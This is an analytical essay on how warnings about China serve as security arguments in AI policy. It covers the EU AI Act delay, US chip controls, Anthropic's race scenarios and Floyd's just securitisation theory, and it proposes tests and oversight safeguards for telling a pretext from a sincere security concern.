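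Both reasons are probably genuine. Companies needed more time because the standards were late, and worry about competitiveness probably made politicians more willing to grant it. But the new deadlines are fixed dates, so companies will get the full delay even if the standards arrive early.

The argument about rivals is also fairly weak for these rules, because they cover how people use AI, not how companies train it. They might slow European businesses in adopting AI, which matters if the contest is about who uses it most. Delaying the rules harms people such as a job applicant whom a program wrongly rejects in early 2027, who will not have the protections that were due to start in August 2026.

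The delay weakened the law less than some critics of regulation wanted. Raposo, who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Legislators also added a ban on "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people. They gave companies until December 2026 to start watermarking AI-generated content, two months less than the Commission had proposed, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry found the wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

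This was hardly securitisation in the Copenhagen School's sense, because the Commission claimed an economic benefit, not a threat to Europe's survival, and asked for an ordinary law. Parliament amended the proposal and passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to the law firm Cooley, the law took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the old deadline.

Statements by European leaders have since been mixed. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, pledged to curtail AI, though Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) questions whether the EU can. In November, an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). That warning is closer to the American argument, but it came too late to explain the delay.

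### Safety advocates and chip controls

Some of the people behind the American chip controls came from the movement to prevent AI catastrophes. Transformer, drawing on a WIRED report, traces key work on the controls to a few people who overlapped at the research centre CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied risks to human survival at Oxford and worked for Eric Schmidt's commission. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan became White House technology advisers. Open Philanthropy, which funded CSET, also funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

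Three ideas became popular in these circles: AGI would come soon, it would come suddenly, and whoever had it first would dominate everyone else. If all three are true, denying China chips for even a few years could decide who controls the technology. But Transformer dates much of the concern about AGI in Biden's administration to the period after ChatGPT's release, which came a month after the October 2022 chip controls. The three ideas therefore explain the later tightening of the controls better than the original decision to impose them.

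Officials said little in public about wanting to reach AGI before China. The Commerce Department justified the controls by citing weapons and human rights, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write in The Wire China that an AGI lead was reportedly part of the motive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Axios reporters who found that private conversations with Biden's top officials always came back to China "regardless of what was said in public". If beating China to AGI was an important reason for the controls, Congress and voters had little chance to question it.

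Anthropic has been much more open. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the 2025 submissions on the AI Action Plan by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as evidence that the industry had adopted the language of national security. In May 2026, Anthropic made the case at length by describing two versions of 2028. In the good version, the United States has tightened its controls and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. Democracies write the rules for AI, and their lead gives China a reason to cooperate. In the bad version, China has gotten around the controls and its models are only a few months behind. It puts them to use faster than its rivals do, sells cheap AI around the world, and makes automated repression easier.

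To reach the good version, Anthropic wants the government to stop chip smuggling, close off China's access to foreign data centres and restrict chipmaking equipment, and it wants Congress to make clear that large-scale distillation is illegal. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures make China look too weak to be close behind. Anthropic attributes the small gap to Chinese talent, smuggled or rented chips, and distillation, so its case depends heavily on how much distillation contributes.

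Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, attacked the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He accuses Anthropic of "strategically" deploying a state of emergency, though not quite of manufacturing one. He points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that the date has since moved to 2028. Ding also objects that the paper offers only two futures, and he argues that China adopts new technology more slowly than Anthropic assumes. Chinese businesses, for example, use cloud computing at half the American rate.

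The most important disagreement is about time. Ding's research on earlier technologies suggests that AI will take a decade or more to change the balance of power. If so, chip controls bring less benefit, and their long-term drawback matters more, because they encourage China to build a chip industry that future controls can't reach. If AI will transform armies and economies by 2028, that drawback comes too late to matter much. Ding's evidence against a sudden acceleration includes an OpenAI project whose small team had to spend its Fridays cleaning up bad AI output. This is weak evidence that change will take decades, and AI has improved quickly since.

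Ding also doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer, and quotes Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race. But the passage he quotes is about the number of teams racing, and the model supports Anthropic's position on the size of the lead.

### Do they feed the rivalry they fear?

Critics say that chip controls and warnings about China make the rivalry worse. The research firm Rhodium Group describes a "snowball effect", in which the United States takes harsher measures and a cornered China looks for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the American approach risks conflict and disrupts progress towards a global framework for AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that the United States and its partners left Chinese institutions out of an international network of AI safety institutes, and that the US government put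 a leading Beijing research academy on a trade blacklist. Ding warns that tougher chip controls could also make it harder to agree on using chips to verify a future treaty.

Some of these critics are deeply worried about AI. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to avoid provoking a race because they fear that humanity could lose control of AI altogether. Safety advocates therefore disagree about whether to use China as an argument.

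Supporters of the controls reply that the controls gain time. They can add that China was trying to make its own chips years before the controls, so it would have been a rival anyway. Anthropic also thinks talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is well ahead. That is plausible if Chinese leaders want something the United States can offer, but they may refuse to sign an agreement that makes their disadvantage permanent.

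Extra time helps only if somebody uses it. Anthropic did so when it held back Mythos, but Congress still hasn't passed a comprehensive AI law.

A more practical defence is that officials listen to security arguments. People who want AI safety rules may get further by warning about China than about a machine that escapes control, and they can try to steer the government's fear towards useful safeguards. Samm Sacks has remarked that attaching China to anything gets it done in Washington, which suggests that officials there do respond to such warnings.

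But officials can accept a warning about a rival without adopting the policy proposed in response. David Sacks took DeepSeek's release of R1 as proof that the race was close and that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's safety order. Sacks said the order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". A month after Anthropic asked for stronger export controls, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's own models.

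### Power, checks and evidence

| Who points to a rival | Who gains | Which checks weaken | What the public can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American opponents of regulation | AI companies | State laws and safety testing | Claims about China, but little of the companies' own data |
| China's government | Party leaders and central ministries | Local discretion, and AI workers' freedom to travel | Very little |
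| EU institutions | Companies that make or use high-risk AI | Protections for people such as job applicants, for 16 months | The law, the votes and the stated reasons |
| Advocates of chip controls | Export-control officials and American AI companies | Public comment and court review, which Congress had already limited for export rules | Anthropic's figures, but not officials' private reasons |

People in the United States and Europe who use the argument to seek fewer rules mostly give companies more freedom. China's government and the advocates of chip controls mostly give officials more power, though American officials are much easier to challenge than Chinese ones. An American company can sue the Commerce Department, lobby Congress and complain to the press, and Anthropic has done some of these things, while a DeepSeek employee whose passport has been taken away has no comparable options.

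The quality of the evidence varies just as much. Anyone can look up whether a European technical standard exists, and analysts can compare Anthropic's estimate of Huawei's production with what Huawei later makes. They have little way to check a security accusation that Beijing gives no evidence for, or a fear about AGI that American officials shared only in private.

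## How can a pretext be told from a sincere security concern?

Outsiders can't observe why a government or company made a decision, and the people who made it may have had several reasons. Even proof that they acted out of self-interest wouldn't show that their warning about a rival was wrong.

Officials occasionally admit that they chose a reason for its effect. In May 2003, two months after the invasion of Iraq, the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, said the Bush administration had made weapons of mass destruction its core reason for the war because they were "the one issue that everyone could agree on". Kaufmann also quotes an unnamed official who insisted that nobody had lied and that "it was just a matter of emphasis". Both officials may have believed that Iraq had the weapons, so a pretext need not be a lie.

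Speech act theory, on which securitisation theory draws, is little help in telling a pretext from a sincere concern. Its sincerity rule says that people who make a promise should mean it, but an insincere promise still counts as a promise. Balzacq (2005) points out that many security claims break the same rule. An audience that can't see the speaker's motives may accept an insincere warning as readily as a sincere one.

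### Just securitisation

Rita Floyd, who teaches security studies at the University of Birmingham, has tried to say when treating something as an emergency is morally permissible. She borrows from the just war tradition, which has spent centuries on the same question about war. In Floyd's *Symposium introduction*, a summary of her theory followed by four critics' responses, she sets five conditions for starting:

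1. There is a real existential threat, likely enough to endanger the survival or essential character of something.
2. That thing deserves protection. A state qualifies if it meets its people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders.
3. The speaker sincerely intends to protect it.
4. The expected good is greater than the expected harm.
5. Emergency measures have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

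During the emergency, officials must act only against that threat, do as little harm as they can, and respect certain human rights. They must stop when the threat is gone, and ideally say so publicly.

Under the fourth condition, the only good that counts is protection from the threat. A company might save a lot of money if the federal government cancelled state AI laws, but on Floyd's theory those savings can't help to justify an emergency measure. Floyd (2019), in *Just Initiation of Securitization*, adds that some real threats are too small to justify one. China gaining permanent control over other countries would be a serious enough threat if it were likely enough, but China selling more chatbots than the United States would hardly qualify.

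A pretext fails Floyd's third condition, while an honest mistake about the threat fails the first, which requires the threat to be real. Floyd holds that no other condition can be met unless the first is, so a critic who shows that the threat is imaginary doesn't need to prove anything about motives. Floyd made the conditions strict on purpose, and accepts that no real case may ever have met them all.

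Floyd's first condition is hard to apply to a rival state. Rataj (2022), in *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, notes that Floyd would judge a rival by its capabilities and intentions, partly by comparing what it says with what it does. But a frightened government and an aggressive one may both build up their weapons, so China's spending on AI doesn't show which kind it has. Floyd can reply that a government may act on the evidence available at the time, without certainty. That helps a government that acted reasonably on bad information, but it doesn't settle how to interpret the spending.

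The criminologist Ian Loader, one of the critics in Floyd's symposium, doubts that officials in a crisis would stop to work through such a list, since they claim there is no time. Floyd answers that there is often time. In Britain, two weeks passed between Boris Johnson first telling people with coronavirus symptoms to stay at home and the lockdown becoming law. Her answer is stronger for AI, because Americans have been warning about Chinese AI since 2017.

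### Is securitisation always harmful?

Some scholars would reject Floyd's project because they think securitisation can't be made just. Claudia Aradau argues that securitisation always rushes decisions and divides people into friends and enemies. Roe (2012), in *Is securitization a 'negative' concept?*, replies that she assumes security has only one logic.

Paul Roe later described three logics for dealing with a threat, using a wave of burglaries as an example. The police can arrest the burglars, which eliminates the threat. Homeowners can fit alarms, which manages it. The town can open youth centres that teach job skills, so that fewer young people turn to burglary. Of these, only the arrests closely resemble war. For AI, cutting off a rival's chips is closest to elimination, guarding models against theft is management, and an agreement to warn each other about accidents might begin to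 transform the relationship.

Roe also objects that ordinary politics can be harmful, since a legislature can debate a cruel law for months and then pass it. Floyd accepts that milder security measures need an ethics of their own, and says she began with the harshest because greater harm needs more justification. That rule is sensible for pretexts too, so a government that wants to suspend fifty states' laws should have to prove its sincerity more thoroughly than one that wants companies to buy better locks.

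### Six questions an outsider can ask

Motives can't be observed, but requests can:

1. Does the speaker accept costs as well as benefits from the threat?
2. Does the request match the danger?
3. Would any evidence change the conclusion?
4. Did the request come before the threat?
5. Would a less restrictive measure do?
6. Does the measure end when the threat does?

A question is useful only if sincere and strategic speakers would tend to differ on it. Whether a request benefits the speaker's employer reveals almost nothing, because nearly everyone's does. Timing can reveal more. Suppose that 60% of strategic speakers and 20% of sincere ones had wanted the same policy before the threat appeared. If half of all speakers are strategic, finding an earlier request raises the chance that this one is from 50% to 75%. (The percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.)

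The Iraq war is an example of a policy that officials wanted before they made the security case for it. Kaufmann writes that Bush and his top officials were determined from early 2001, months before the September attacks, to remove Saddam Hussein, and began campaigning publicly for a war in the summer of 2002. Condoleezza Rice, later Bush's national security adviser, had written in 2000 that any weapons of mass destruction Iraq acquired would be "unusable", because using them would lead to Iraq's destruction. By 2002 the administration was describing Hussein as a madman whom nobody could deter.

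But Kenneth Pollack, an analyst outside the administration, changed his mind just as completely. In 1999 he saw no better alternative to containing Iraq, and after the attacks he wrote an influential book in favour of invading. People can sincerely change their minds after a shock. An old request can also be a good one, as when a fire officer who has asked for sprinklers for years asks again after a fire.

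Asking about evidence exposes circular arguments. Bush's officials treated Hussein's hostility as evidence that he had the weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his hostility. People can argue about AI in a similar way, by saying that safety rules are too risky when China is close and would waste the country's lead when China is far behind. Anyone who says both should be able to name a gap between the two countries at which they would accept the rules.

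The last two questions are mainly about the measure itself. A legislator can sincerely fear China and still write a law that is too broad or lasts too long.

### Three cases

Below are the answers to these questions for the 2025 proposal to ban state AI laws, the American chip controls of October 2022, and proposals to make AI companies guard their model weights better.

| Question | Ban on state laws | Chip controls | Security for model weights |
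| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts costs? | Very few | Yes, though chip companies paid most of them | Depends on who is asking |
| Matches the danger? | Poorly | Depends which danger | Well, for theft |
| Could evidence change it? | Supporters named none | Not if the aim is the largest possible lead | Yes |
| Request came first? | Unclear | Probably not | Yes |
| Less restrictive measure? | Yes | Disputed | Hard to think of one |
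| Ends with the threat? | No, it ends after ten years | No end date | The threat has no clear end |

The ban on state laws does worst because it was so broad, though the section of the budget bill that contained it was only 450 words long, according to Tuquero (2025). Senator Maria Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* notes that the House version covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI models. Cantwell opposed the ban, but the breadth of the wording isn't in dispute. The ban would have applied to state rules on landlords' and employers' software that have little to do with China.

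The costs would have fallen mainly on states and their residents. The Senate version made states choose between their AI laws and federal broadband money. Ted Cruz's side said $500 million was at stake, but according to a Senate Commerce Committee press release (2025), the text put the full $42 billion at risk. The release also lists opponents of the ban, including the Heritage Foundation, the conservative think tank that led Project 2025. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite that policy agenda for its demand that Americans stop aiding China's "authoritarian approach to artificial intelligence". A policy probably doesn't follow from a security concern if people who share the concern reject the policy.

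Opponents of the bill also invoked China. In the same press release, they called another part of the bill, on radio frequencies, a "massive giveaway to China". The six questions apply to that claim too.

Narrower options also existed, such as the failed five-year compromise that The Decoder reported on. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would override state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the leading AI companies would face audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours, so a less restrictive measure may still be unable to pass.

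None of this shows that Cruz doesn't fear China. He negotiated the narrower version, but a senator short of votes would do that whether or not he was sincere. Supporters also said openly that they wanted to spare companies a patchwork of state laws, which explains the text much better than fear of China does. They seem to have used China as an extra argument for a policy they already had another reason to want, which is a milder fault than hiding the real reason.

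For the chip controls, the answers to these questions conflict. A government seeking an excuse to help its favourite companies wouldn't normally start by blocking sales by Nvidia. American worries about China's army also predated the controls. But Jake Sullivan wanted "as large of a lead as possible", and no discovery about China could show that such a lead was large enough. The controls were also too broad for a concern about weapons, though about right for holding back Chinese AI in general.

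The most likely explanation is that officials sincerely feared China but didn't give all their reasons. This fits reports that some of them privately wanted to reach AGI first. Their conduct might be acceptable under Floyd's theory, because she requires sincerity about protecting the thing they named, the United States, and they were probably sincere about that. But an official can pass a test for sincerity and still avoid accountability by keeping an important reason from Congress.

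Two of the questions are misleading when applied to protecting model weights. Technology companies guarded their secrets long before anyone worried about Chinese spies, so the request came first, but that is no reason to doubt that spies are a problem. The measure also shouldn't end if China stops being a threat, because criminals would still want the weights. Keeping the most advanced models from spreading also makes it less likely that AI progress speeds up out of control, according to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells.

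Evidence could change the conclusion, since there would be much less to protect if Chinese companies were giving away models as good as the best American ones. Better security is a close but incomplete match for the threat because it doesn't stop distillation, which needs only the model's answers.

Who the rule burdens depends on how it is written. A company that keeps its weights secret would have to pay for guards and work more slowly, but one that publishes its weights couldn't comply, and a closed competitor might support the rule for that reason. Congress could avoid this by applying the rule only to weights a company has chosen to keep secret. The rule would then protect against theft whatever a company's motive for supporting it.

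### Safeguards that work whatever the motive

Legislators have to act before they know what an official really thinks, but they can set up procedures that expose a weak claim whether the official is lying, mistaken or sincere.

The government can publish its estimate of the threat. American intelligence agencies concluded in October 2002 that Hussein was unlikely to launch an unprovoked attack on the United States with weapons of mass destruction, and The Washington Post reported this before Congress voted on the war. According to Kaufmann, the administration never seriously explained why it disagreed. It didn't have to, because people found the president more credible than his critics, and the press and the opposition didn't push for an explanation. Publishing an estimate gives critics evidence, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will listen to them. It should work somewhat better for AI,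 because anyone can test a published Chinese model and compare the result with the government's estimate.

The other four safeguards were all involved in the case of one secret programme. After September 2001, the National Security Agency collected vast numbers of records of who phoned whom in the United States. Most Americans learned of it only in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the details.

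Independent reviewers with access to secrets were effective once they began investigating. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal body whose members can read classified files, reported in January 2014 that it couldn't find one case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States. An outsider couldn't have established that. But the board investigated only after the leak, and it could only recommend changes. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left too few for it to do official business. A reviewer of AI threats would need protection from dismissal by the officials it reviews.

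Courts can demand evidence, but their rulings can depend on whether they hear both sides. A secret surveillance court repeatedly approved the phone programme after hearing only from the government. In May 2015 an ordinary appeals court heard both sides and ruled that the law had never authorised it.

Courts can also reject a weak claim about China. In January 2021 the Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi on a list of Chinese military companies, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon relied largely on Xiaomi's work on 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder. A federal judge found this evidence inadequate and blocked the decision in March, and the Pentagon gave up in May. Xiaomi could sue because the ordinary rules for challenging an agency applied. Congress has exempted export controls from most of those rules, so a company in Anthropic's position in June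 2026 had a much harder case to bring.

If a measure has an expiry date, its supporters have to win the argument again to keep it. The law behind the phone programme was due to lapse in June 2015, so Congress had to vote, and lawmakers ended the bulk collection. But renewal can easily become routine. When the main American law on export controls lapsed in 2001, George W. Bush kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency, and presidents renewed the emergency every year until Congress passed a new law in 2018.

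The legal scholar Fiona de Londras, another critic in Floyd's symposium, describes the same habit at the United Nations. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 2001, the Security Council ordered every member state to change its criminal law on terrorist financing and set up a committee to monitor them. More offices followed, some with time limits, but de Londras writes that these mandates are "always renewed". The changes to national law had no time limit. Floyd takes her to mean that the agencies have come to need the threat. She suggests that they might let go of it if they were given another real threat to work on, but she isn't sure this would be morally justifiable.

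An expiry date is more useful if it comes soon and if someone has to publish evidence before each renewal. The ten-year term of the ban on state AI laws is longer than the time since ChatGPT came out. A three-year term would at least force Congress to look at China's models again before renewing the ban.

Reports to legislatures fail when legislators can't discuss them publicly. The Senate Intelligence Committee knew about the NSA's collection of phone records years before the public did. At a public hearing in March 2013, committee member Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew this was wrong, but he couldn't say so without revealing classified information.

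A public summary alongside the secret report would have made that answer harder to give. For the 2026 framework on new AI models, officials could publish how many models they reviewed, how long each review took and how often they asked a company to delay or limit a release. Congress could then see whether officials were treating one company differently from the rest.
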